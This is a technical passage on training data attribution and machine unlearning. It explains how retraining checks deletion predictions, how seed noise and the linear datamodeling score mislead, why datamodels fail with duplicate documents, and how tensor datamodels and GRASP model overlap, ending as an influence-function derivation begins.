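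The article does not mention trained models. It plainly covers deleting a record from a database, but it is less clear whether parameters shaped by that record are also personal data. Ginart and colleagues reported in 2019 that, according to legal scholars, continuing to use a system trained on deleted data could be illegal under some interpretations. The same scholars concluded that fulfilling the aims of the right to be forgotten may be impossible in AI systems.

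Even if the duty extends to models, Article 17 does not specify how close an altered model must be to a retrained one. An organisation using SISA or exact k-means would have the simplest case for compliance, because the procedure guarantees the result. With certified removal, a regulator would have to accept some value of $c$ and $\delta$. An organisation using a post hoc method without a certificate could offer only test results, and a person who asked for erasure could not check the outcome by inspecting the model's parameters.

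## Finding the true answer by retraining, and scoring a prediction

To check a prediction, someone has to retrain the model without $D$ at least once and measure the result:

1. Write down $D$, the measurement $\phi$ and the full training recipe before training anything.
2. Set the downweight of every example in $D$ to 1 and change nothing else.
3. Train again, either once with the original random choices or several times with fresh ones.
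4. Measure each new model, and also models trained with $D$ under the same kind of randomness. The difference is the true effect of the deletion.

Fixed randomness is easy to get wrong. If a developer deletes one line from a file of 50,000 examples and reruns the same code with the same seed (the number that starts the random generator), the shuffle will usually put all the other examples in a different order. The two runs may then differ as much as runs with different seeds. Giving the deleted examples zero weight, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, avoids the reordering. Retraining with an empty deletion set is a useful check. If the measurement changes, some randomness is still not fixed, often because parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order. The size of that change limits how precisely anyone can check a prediction.

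We also have to choose how long to retrain, because with fewer examples we can't match both the original number of passes over the data and the original number of steps. Suppose the model in the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 9 starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each number in turn. After two passes (six steps), it outputs 2.007. Without the 9, it outputs 0.525 after two passes (four steps) and 0.715 after six steps (three passes). The deletion therefore lowers the output by 1.482 if we keep the number of passes fixed, or by 1.292 if we keep the number of steps fixed. The two answers would agree if training ran to convergence, but training for large models often stops well before that. Giving the 9 zero weight is equivalent here to keeping the number of passes fixed, because the model skips the 9 and still makes two passes.

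Retraining on less data for the same number of passes means taking fewer training steps, which matters most for large deletions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* retrained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 for 24 passes, so each took about half as many steps as a model trained on everything. These classifiers can still be compared fairly with each other because they all took the same number of steps, but comparing one with the full model mixes the effect of missing data with that of shorter training.

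Many language models are pretrained on a huge, general collection of text, then fine-tuned more briefly on a smaller dataset. Retraining only the fine-tuning phase takes far less computation than repeating both, but it only measures the effect of removing $D$ from the fine-tuning data. If the pretraining text also covers the subject of $D$, the retrained model may still have learned about it, and the measured effect will be smaller than if both phases had left that subject out. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which the pretraining text could not have contained.

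### How many runs it takes to see one example

Fresh randomness in each run makes small effects hard to see. Suppose the loss on a sentence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one document raises the average loss by 0.02. If a developer trains one model with the document and one without it, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is seven times the effect, and it will have the wrong sign about 44% of the time.

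Averaging helps, but slowly. With $n$ runs in each arm of the experiment (one arm with the document, one without), the standard error of the difference is $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a test at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so four times out of five. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.1}{0.02}\right)^2 = 392,$$

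or about 400 runs per arm and 800 in total. An effect half as large would need four times as many. An effect of 0.2, which is more like what one might hope for from deleting a whole topic, would need only about four runs per arm, or a few more once we allow for having to estimate the standard deviation from so few. The runs with the document can serve for many deletion questions, but even with an unlimited supply of them, each new question about an effect of 0.02 takes about 200 runs.

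Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the losses of two runs with the same seed have correlation $r$, the developer needs about $392(1-r)$ pairs, or about 39 pairs at $r = 0.9$. But small differences can grow during training, so it's better to measure the correlation than to assume it.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) measured this noise by training small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photos, with and without each image. Each case had 50 models, made up of five late checkpoints from each of ten training runs. For every pair of a training image and a test image, the study computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no average effect. When the runs started from different initial parameters, the p-values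 averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photos, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When the initial parameters were fixed and only the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487.

The problem was probably worse than their test indicated, because the test treats all 2,500 differences between a model with the image and one without it as independent, although they come from only 20 runs. The training sets were also tiny, and a single image usually matters less in a larger set. A minority of pairs showed a consistent effect in most of the experiments, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

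Newer measurements show that noise from the random seed can outweigh the effect of the data even when half the data is missing. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* compares two variances: how much the measurement varies between seeds for the same subset, and how much its average varies between subsets. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch, the median ratio of the first to the second was 3.43, so the seed affected the output for a typical test image more than the choice of which 25,000 photos to train on. The ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. It was 0.19 for BERT, another older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Fine-tuned models all start from the same pretrained parameters, which probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks and models differ too.

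### The linear datamodeling score

Because single-example effects are so noisy, researchers usually test predictions on large random subsets. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced along with the predictor of that name. To compute it for one measurement:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the measurement over the seeds.
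3. Predict the measurement for each subset. Most methods give every training example a score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Rank the subsets by true value and again by predicted value.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the two rankings. If no values tie and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$, this is

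$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

A score of 1 means the predicted and true results are in the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Researchers then average the scores over many measurements, such as the outputs on 2,000 test images. The software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 subsets, each a random half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 subsets with 5 to 100 retrainings each, so one test can take 10,000 training runs.

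This example has five subsets and two prediction methods, P and Q. The model trained on all the data has a loss of 1.00.

| Subset | True loss | Rank | P predicts | Rank | Q predicts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.22 | 2 | 1.020 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 4 | 1.30 | 3 | 1.035 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.010 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 5 | 1.41 | 5 | 1.050 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.028 | 3 |

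P swaps subsets 2 and 5, so their rank differences are 1 in size and the rest are 0. The squares add up to 2, so the score is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Q ranks every subset correctly and scores 1.

### Errors that a ranking hides

Every change that Q predicts is ten times too small. For subset 4, the loss rises by 0.50, but Q predicts a rise of 0.05. Q's average absolute error is 0.257, while P's is 0.052. Always predicting "no change" would give an average error of 0.286, so Q is barely better than that despite its perfect LDS.

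LDS compares rankings, which stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it can't detect errors of scale. Such an error could reverse the conclusion in the artist's case. If deleting the pictures would cut the probability of the image from 40% to 4%, a method like Q would predict a drop to only 36.4%, suggesting that the pictures hardly mattered.

Real methods make errors of this kind. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, had the wrong order of magnitude, and they had to rescale the predictions to plot them beside the true losses. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that one of TRAK's approximations introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. This separation is enough to find examples worth inspecting,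 but not to estimate how far a probability would fall.

A published score should therefore come with an absolute error in the units of the measurement, and the error from predicting no change. The units matter too. If the model's probability for the right label rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by 0.009, but the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, rise by 2.3. An error of 0.1 would be large compared with the change in loss but small compared with the change in log-odds.

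### Noise in the score itself

Training noise lowers the LDS even of a perfect predictor. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of seed variance to subset variance from the measurements above, and let $R$ be the number of seeds per subset. The noise is unrelated to the prediction, so it leaves their covariance unchanged on average, but it multiplies the variance of the measured outcome by $1 + \lambda/R$. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation this gives

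$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

and in the tests of *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, the rank correlation differed from the ordinary one by at most about 0.02.

With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect predictor of the average would score about 0.48 with one seed per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. With the GPT-2 ratio of 0.39, it would score 0.85 with a single seed. A score of 0.4 from single runs could therefore be close to the best possible for CIFAR-10 but less than half of the best possible for GPT-2. The TRAK paper noted this effect in 2023, reporting lower scores with one model per subset than with five.

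Using more seeds per subset reduces this bias, but a fixed compute budget then covers fewer subsets. An alternative that takes less compute is to train at least two models per subset, estimate the seed variance from their disagreement, and subtract its contribution before computing the correlation. In the three settings above, a related calculation reproduced the usual five-seed score equally accurately with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

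Single-model prediction has no seed noise, so a perfect method scores 1. Papers use the name LDS both for these scores and for scores against an average over seeds, although the two have different maximum values.

A score based on only a few subsets can also be high by chance. Five subsets have 120 possible orders, and five of these score 0.9 or more, so a random guess would match or beat P about once in 24 attempts. Using few subsets also biases the average score towards zero. If the true rank correlation is 0.5 and the data follow a bell curve, the average score is about 0.42 with five subsets and 0.49 with fifty. Averaging over 2,000 test images removes most of the random error but none of this bias. A standard statistical correction removes the bias, and on CIFAR-10, scores from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as scores from 96 without it.

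### Random subsets and the sets people ask about

People usually want to delete a related group, such as one author's work, one topic or every copy of a document. Random subsets almost never leave out such a group completely. In Gunn's test case, a random half of the data would omit all 18 names with an "x" about once in 262,000 draws. With the usual 50 or 100 subsets, every subset will almost certainly contain at least one of those names.

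This hides errors about overlapping examples. In the earlier example with two 9s, deleting both has three times the effect of deleting one. If the effects of single deletions added up, an assumption called additivity, deleting both would have only twice the effect. Suppose a large dataset contains such a pair and each test subset drops a random 1% of the examples. Only about one subset in 10,000 will drop both copies, so a method that ignores the overlap will look nearly perfect on this pair but still mispredict the effect of deleting both.

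Gunn makes the same objection in general terms. There are theoretical reasons to expect additivity to give bounded error under random perturbations, but they may not apply when many closely related examples are removed. Tests on random subsets therefore evaluate additive methods in the setting where theory favours them.

*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) proves that a model retrained without a random part of its data should do as well on the deleted examples as on new examples from the same source. If a classifier labels 93% of new photos correctly, it should also label about 93% of the randomly deleted ones correctly. This need not hold when the deletion isn't random. If the developer deletes every photo of a dog, the retrained classifier has no examples from which to learn the label "dog", so it should mislabel the deleted photos.

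One way to make the test more realistic is to sample whole groups. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for image generators, drawing 100 test subsets that keep a quarter, half or three quarters of the contributors. Among the subsets that keep half, about half contain none of a given person's work. But when two contributors have very similar pictures, each can still mask the effect of removing the other's, so this doesn't replace a test on the particular sets that matter.

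Some newer methods predict the effect of a whole set directly instead of adding up scores. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) subtracts a penalty when examples in a set push the model in the same direction, so near-copies count for less than the sum of their scores. On a language model with 50 million parameters, it averaged an LDS of 0.361 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.174 for the best older method. GRASP's correlation is still weak, partly because of seed noise. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, reducing such a method's output to one score per example discards its information about joint effects, so a fair test has to use its predictions for whole sets.

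Yu and colleagues varied the amount of repetition. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 50 invented facts and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents stating a fact above all the others. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, while a plain word-matching search did well throughout. The experiment measured retrieval rather than the effect of a deletion, but with 50 documents per fact, someone who used TRAK's ranking to choose $D$ would have left most of the relevant documents in the training set.

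### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more direct test removes the examples that a method ranks highest and retrains. Bae and colleagues take 100 test examples that the model classifies correctly. For each one, they remove the $k$ training examples that the method ranks as most helpful, retrain with several seeds, and check whether the model now gets it wrong on average. A variant called the brittleness test counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction flips. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses it alongside LDS. Recent papers often report both kinds of result, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) does for GPT-2.

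These tests use chosen deletion sets, and a successful test shows that the removed examples mattered as a group. But the tests don't check numerical predictions, so a method can pick the right examples and still be wrong by a factor of ten about their effect. They also can't reveal important examples that the method ranked low, except by comparison with a method that found them. A good ranking can fail when examples are redundant. If a prediction depends on 60 near-copies and the test removes the top 50, the remaining ten may be enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Whether a label flips also depends partly on how confident the model was before the deletion.

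This test also needs separate retrainings for each method, because each method chooses its own sets, whereas in an LDS test every method can use the same retrained models. The study of data contributors therefore ran this test only for the baselines with the best LDS in each category, so it doesn't show whether a method that did poorly on random subsets would have done better on chosen ones.

Most of these weaknesses have simple remedies. Researchers can record the predicted measurement for each removed set before retraining and report the error afterwards. Retraining without a random set of the same size from the same class gives a baseline, since losing any 500 photos of dogs may make the model worse at recognizing dogs. Researchers can also retrain without a few sets that no attribution method chose, such as all the work of one author, and score every method on those.

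### A checklist for published scores

- Subset size: compare the share of data that the test left out with the share you want to delete. The scores of MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, are near 1 when 1% of the data is missing but lower at 20%.
- Number of retrainings: look for the number of subsets as well as the number of test examples. Two thousand test examples on five subsets still rest on only five different training sets.
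- Seeds: find out whether the retrainings used one fixed seed or fresh ones, how many runs went into each average, and whether anyone corrected for noise.
- Measurement: check that the test used the quantity you care about. A good score for the loss on a sentence doesn't guarantee a good score for the probability of a whole generated image.
- Absolute error: ask for it in the units of the measurement, next to the error of predicting no change. If the paper gives only a correlation, use the method for ranking.
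- Deletion sets: look for results on chosen sets, such as one author, one topic or all near-copies of a document, as well as on random ones. If there are none, retrain without one such set yourself before relying on the method for others like it.

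## Fitting a predictor to many retrained models

The linear datamodeling score requires retraining a model on many random subsets of the training data. A developer who has done this can also fit a predictor to the results. Each run pairs a subset with a measurement of the resulting model, and regression can estimate how the measurement depends on which examples were in the subset. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) proposed this method and called the fitted function a datamodel.

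### Building a datamodel

1. Choose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data to keep, and draw $M$ random subsets of that size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record the measurement.
3. Set some of the runs aside. On the rest, fit a simple function that takes the list of examples present and returns a predicted measurement.
4. Use some of the reserved runs to tune the fit and the others to test it on new subsets.

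The function's input is a 0 or a 1 for each example, showing whether it was in the training set, with no information about the example's content. If two training photos show the same dog, the fitted function can reflect this only through the results of training models with and without those photos.

Ilyas and colleagues use a linear function. With downweights, it reads

$$g(w) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\,(1 - w_i),$$

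so every example that stays in the training set adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$, and a deleted one adds nothing. According to this function, deleting $D$ lowers the measurement by the sum of $\beta_i$ over the members of $D$, which a computer can add up almost instantly. To find the weights, the regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(g(w^{(j)}) - y_j\big)^2 + \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\beta_i|,$$

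where $w^{(j)}$ lists the downweights in run $j$ (all 0 or 1) and $y_j$ is the measurement from that run. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty, known as the lasso, that sets small weights to exactly zero. It suits the expectation that most training examples have no bearing on a given output. Without it, the regression also fits the noise between runs. In tests on photos, 300,000 models with no penalty gave worse predictions for new subsets than 10,000 models with a well-chosen one.

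For an image classifier, the measurement is the margin, the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and it changes gradually with the classifier's confidence. Recording only "right" or "wrong" would discard the information about confidence, and least-squares regression handles yes-or-no outcomes poorly.

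The kept fraction $\alpha$ controls whether the datamodel picks up the effects of large or small groups of similar examples. Suppose the target is a photo of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset keeps 95% of the data, each one contains many similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and every plane gets a weight near zero, even if the planes matter a lot together. If the subsets keep only 10%, some contain very few such planes, and the regression divides the resulting drop in the margin among the planes. The fraction should be high when the target is an unusual photo that the model classifies correctly because of two or three training images. At 10%, each subset is missing so much other data that the regression has trouble isolating the effect of those few images.

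Ilyas and colleagues show a case where the datamodel fitted at 10% gave high weights to a set of near-duplicates of the target, but the one fitted at 50% did not. They had no theory for choosing the fraction, so they fitted datamodels at several.

### Three hundred thousand image classifiers

The main study used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos and 10,000 test photos. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of the training photos. To test the resulting datamodels, they drew new random halves, trained 100 classifiers on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99.

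Averaging over 100 runs removes nearly all the seed noise, so this result describes the average model and not any single training run. The correlation pools all the test photos and is partly due to some photos being easier than others whatever the training set. But the relation was also close to a straight line for each of three randomly picked photos taken separately.

The datamodels were fitted to random halves of the training set, so predicting the effect of deleting chosen examples from the full set is a harder test. For each target photo, the researchers tried 30 deletion sets of 10 to 1,280 training images. Some sets held the images with the highest or lowest datamodel weights, and others held the images that three other attribution methods ranked closest to the target. Predicted and true effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photos. These figures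 pool small and large deletions, which raises the correlation because large deletions usually have large effects. They are still good evidence that a linear function can make useful predictions for subsets quite unlike those it was fitted to.

The same datamodels can be used to look for small deletion sets that change a prediction. For 300 random test photos, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 10, 20, 40 and more training images with the highest weights, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin down to zero. They then raised this estimate by 20% to be safe. For about half of the photos, removing fewer than 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the classifier wrong on average. (The paper gives this number as 250 elsewhere.) For a fifth of the photos, fewer than 40 were enough, while the best competing method needed more than 600.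 Retraining without the selected images confirmed the change for over 90% of the 300 photos. Smaller sets may exist, so the classifiers could be even more fragile.

### One pool of models for many questions

The training runs don't depend on the target photo, so a developer can run every model on every photo and fit a separate datamodel to each photo's results. Ilyas and colleagues fitted 60,000 datamodels, one for each test photo and one for each training photo. For a training photo, they used only the runs whose subset left it out. Because measurements on the same model share the noise from its random seed, the errors of different datamodels are correlated.

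The developer can also use the pool to predict a measurement that nobody had thought of when training began, as the data deletion problem requires. To do so, the developer has to keep all the models, run the new measurement on each of them, and fit a new datamodel before making the first prediction. After that, the prediction for each deletion set is only a sum.

Training one classifier on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. Training 300,000 of them therefore took about 59 days of processor time, which a university laboratory can spread over several machines. Including the models trained on other fractions of the data and on satellite photos, the project trained about four million networks.

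This is not feasible for a large language model. Training 300,000 models on half the data takes as much computation as 150,000 full training runs, and developers of large models can rarely do more than a few. Smaller pools give less accurate predictions, and even the 1,000 models that Georgiev and colleagues found sufficient for unlearning would be too many. Larger datasets add to the difficulty because each run takes longer and the regression has more weights to estimate.

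### Two copies of one document

Datamodels of this kind rest on additivity. In terms of the response function, this assumption reads

$$f(\mathbf{1}_D) - f(\mathbf{0}) = \sum_{i \in D} \big(f(\mathbf{1}_{\{i\}}) - f(\mathbf{0})\big).$$

This holds for every $D$ exactly when $f$ is linear in the downweights, at least where each downweight is 0 or 1.

It fails for a pair of duplicates. Suppose two copies of a document state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and the model answers a question about the fact correctly if at least one copy is kept. With a measurement of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the response function is

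$$f(w_1, w_2) = 1 - w_1 w_2.$$

When the training data contains two copies of a fact, deleting both removes the fact from the model, but deleting only one has no effect. An additive predictor therefore wrongly predicts that deleting both has no effect.

A datamodel does somewhat better because it learns from subsets in which either copy, or both, may be missing. In random halves of a large dataset, the four possible cases are about equally common. When the first copy is present, $f$ is always 1. When it is absent, $f$ averages 0.5, because the second copy is there half the time. The best slope for $w_1$ is therefore $-0.5$, and by symmetry the slope for $w_2$ is the same. The overall average of $f$ is 0.75, which fixes the constant at 1.25. The best linear fit is

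$$g(w_1, w_2) = 1.25 - 0.5\,w_1 - 0.5\,w_2.$$

| Deleted | True value | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither copy | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| first copy | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| second copy | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| both copies | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

Each predicted value is off by 0.25. The fit predicts a drop of 0.5 for deleting one copy, when the true drop is zero, and a drop of 1 for deleting both, which is correct.

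That correct answer depends on having used random halves. If each model is trained on a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, each copy gets a weight of $1 - \alpha$, the probability that the other copy is missing. The predicted drop for deleting both copies is only 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 75%, and 1.8 when it is 10%, which is more than the largest possible drop. The true effect of the deletion is the same in all three cases, but the prediction changes with $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the deletion.

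### Why additivity often holds for random subsets

Linear datamodels fit well on CIFAR-10, though they should fit badly if real training data were full of such pairs. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the details of the network or its training. The paper treats the measurement, averaged over seeds, as a function of which examples are present. Harmonic analysis breaks such a function into a constant, one term for each example, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on, much as a sound can be broken into pure tones.

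For random halves, let $x_i = 1$ if example $i$ is present and $x_i = -1$ if it is absent. The two-copies function then becomes

$$f = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 x_2.$$

Over random subsets these terms are uncorrelated, so the best linear fit keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops the rest. Saunshi and colleagues prove that its mean squared error equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the dropped terms. Here only the last term is dropped, so the mean squared error is $(1/4)^2 = 1/16$, and its square root matches the 0.25 in the table.

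They also prove that each example's weight in the best unpenalized fit is the average effect of adding it to a random subset. This average need not resemble the effect of deleting the example from the full dataset. In the two-copies case, the average effect is 0.5, but deleting one copy from the full dataset has no effect.

The remaining question is why the pair terms and higher ones should be small in practice. The argument of Saunshi and colleagues uses a quantity called noise stability. Draw a random training set, then form a second one by leaving each example's status as it is with probability $q$ and drawing it afresh otherwise. Noise stability is the average product of the measurements from the two training sets, and here we divide it by the average squared measurement to get $h(q)$, which is at most 1. Terms that involve many examples lower it the most, because a term survives the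 redrawing only if all its examples do. This gives the bound

$$\frac{\text{squared error of the best linear fit}}{\text{average squared measurement}} \le \frac{1 - h(q)}{1 - q^2}.$$

Two large training sets that share a random core and differ only in the random remainder should produce models that behave similarly. If so, $h(q)$ is close to 1 and the linear fit must be good. In the two-copies example, $h(0.5)$ is about 0.85, so the bound is 0.19, while the true ratio is 1/12, or about 0.08.

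However, this argument guarantees less for data deletion than it first seems to, because its bound compares the error with the overall size of the measurement rather than with how much the measurement changes when data is deleted. A measurement that barely changes satisfies the bound easily, because a constant is also a linear function. For the two copies, the linear fit's error is a twelfth of the average squared measurement but a third of the variance.

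In an experiment with 1,000 test images, noise stability was above 0.9 for about 44% of them. It was low for images whose margin was close to zero, and the estimated quality of the linear fit was also lower for these images. A deletion is most likely to change the label of such images. Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the quality of the fit before building a datamodel. The number of training runs needed for this estimate depends on the accuracy wanted but not on the size of the dataset, so a developer could check whether a linear datamodel is worth the computation.

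### What more training runs cannot fix

Gunn objects that under additivity, more computation does not bring the error down to zero. A datamodel can be wrong because the regression had too few runs to estimate the weights well, or because even the best linear function has the wrong shape. More runs reduce only the first error. With a million retrainings on random halves, the regression would estimate the weights of the two copies very precisely, but the fit would still be off by 0.25.

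*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports results on a task with many overlapping sources. Doubling the number of retrained models from 512 to 1,024 lowered a linear datamodel's normalized squared error only from 0.687 to 0.669. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. On the same runs, the error of kernel regression, which can fit nonlinear relationships, fell from 0.386 to 0.257.

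Gunn's other objection is that the errors can be much larger for chosen deletion sets. Saunshi and colleagues describe simple settings in which adding up individual effects is wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the deleted group.

The predictor can also be far off when the training data contains several copies of a document. If ten copies state the fact and any one is enough for the model to learn it, a copy matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one of every 512 random halves of the data. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.002, which the lasso penalty would probably cut to zero. Even without the penalty, the predicted drop for deleting all ten is 0.02, while the true drop is 1. Training on smaller subsets doesn't solve this, because when each subset keeps 10% of the data, each copy gets a weight of 0.39 and the predicted drop is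 3.9.

The 0.96 correlation on CIFAR-10 shows that chosen sets don't always cause such failures. But those sets held at most 2.6% of the training images, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so many similar images probably remained in most cases. A web-scale text collection with dozens of copies of the same article is closer to the ten-copies case, especially when the question is about that article.

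### Learning which groups overlap

The obvious remedy is to add terms for pairs of examples, but 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs, and ten copies of a document would need a term for all ten at once. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* first divides the training data into a small number of groups, each either present or absent as a whole. It then looks for a compact formula that allows interactions of any size. One version is a sum of $K$ products,

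$$g(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \prod_{i=1}^{d} (a_{ki} + b_{ki} z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if group $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. With 24 groups and four products, the regression has to find 192 numbers, although there are nearly 17 million possible combinations of groups. Ten copies that can replace each other need only two products, because the response function is 1 minus the product of all ten values of $1 - z_i$. A second version multiplies small matrices in a chain, one per group, and works best if related groups are next to each other in the chain.

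The main test used arithmetic questions that require three steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some groups of training data covered the same step and could replace each other, but a model needed groups covering different steps to answer correctly. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch on each combination of groups.

| Predictor | Error, 512 runs | Error, 1,024 runs | Error for removing all sources of one step |
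|---|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodel | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With selected pairs and triples | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Chain of matrices | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The first two columns give the normalized squared error on random combinations. The last column gives the error on chosen deletions, in the units of the performance measure, for predictors fitted to 1,024 runs. On random combinations, both tensor versions had lower error with 512 runs than any other method in the table had with 1,024. A more flexible predictor can do better on random combinations but worse on the deletion someone cares about. With 1,024 runs, the predictor with selected pairs and triples had less than half the linear datamodel's error on random combinations, but more than twice its error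 when all sources of one step were removed.

The advantage was smaller outside the arithmetic task, which was designed to contain strong interactions. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different selections of sport and music examples. On new selections, a linear datamodel explained 0.579 of the variance, the sum of products explained 0.668, and a combination of several such fits explained 0.734. Adding only pairs to the linear datamodel gave 0.565, slightly worse than the linear datamodel alone. On a news classification task, the chain of matrices was slightly better than other methods at estimating each group's average contribution from 128 runs, but simpler methods did better overall across the numbers of runs they tried.

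Tensor datamodels still require hundreds of retrained models, and they can predict only the effects of deleting groups chosen at the start. If an artist's pictures are spread over several groups, the predictor can't estimate the effect of deleting those pictures alone.

### Computing the overlap from one trained model

GRASP, the method of Min and colleagues, uses a single trained model to estimate the overlap between documents, which avoids retraining for each new question. For each training document, it stores short summaries of the model's internal state near the end of the document and of the gap between the words the model predicted and the actual ones. A document counts as relevant to a target if both summaries match the target's. GRASP scores a set of documents by adding up their relevance and subtracting a penalty for overlap.

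The penalty comes from a bound on a single training step. Let $u_i$ be the direction in which document $i$ pushes the parameters, $v$ the gradient of the target's loss, $\eta$ the step size, and $L$ a limit on how fast that gradient can change. A step that combines all the documents in a set $S$ lowers the target's loss by at least

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} \langle v, u_i \rangle - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\Big\|\sum_{i \in S} u_i\Big\|^2.$$

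The first part is additive. The second involves the squared length of the combined push, which depends on how closely the documents' pushes align. If two documents each push with length 1, the squared length is 4 when they push in the same direction, 2 when they push at right angles and 0 when they push in opposite directions. Near-copies therefore get the largest penalty. The bound doesn't cover a full training run, and $L$ is unknown, so Min and colleagues keep only the form of the expression and choose the strength of the penalty on separate development tasks.

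GRASP took 0.27 days to prepare its summaries for a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 days for TRAK. It then scored 100,000 candidate subsets in about 5 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for TRAK. GRASP therefore needs far less computation than any pool of retrained models. But it rescales its components before adding them, so its scores rank subsets and don't predict the loss itself.

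As with the tensor datamodels, we can ask how much of the improvement comes from modelling interactions. GRASP's additive part alone had an average rank correlation of 0.086 with the true results, compared with 0.360 for the full method. When Min and colleagues shuffled the overlap values among the pairs of documents, the correlation was 0.237. More than half of the gain over the additive part therefore remained without the right information about which documents overlapped.

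The gain also depends on how much data is missing. In tests on science questions, when the subsets kept 20% of the data, the rank correlation was −0.292 for the additive part and 0.516 for the full method. When they kept 95%, the correlations were 0.065 and 0.279. At 99%, both were 0.210, so the overlap penalty made no difference. Most deletion questions concern far less than 1% of the training data. However, these tests sampled their subsets instead of choosing them for overlap, and the ten copies of a document can be a tiny share of the data even though deleting all of them removes the fact.

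## Predicting from the finished model with influence functions

Fitting a datamodel takes hundreds or thousands of retrained models, while an influence function needs only the finished one. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the model's final parameters to predict the effect of a deletion. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small models, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

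### The derivative at a minimum

Suppose that training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss. With downweights, and with $\ell_i$ now standing for the plain loss on example $i$ without the step size, these parameters are

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n (1 - w_i)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

At a minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (1 - w_i)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(w)) = 0.$$

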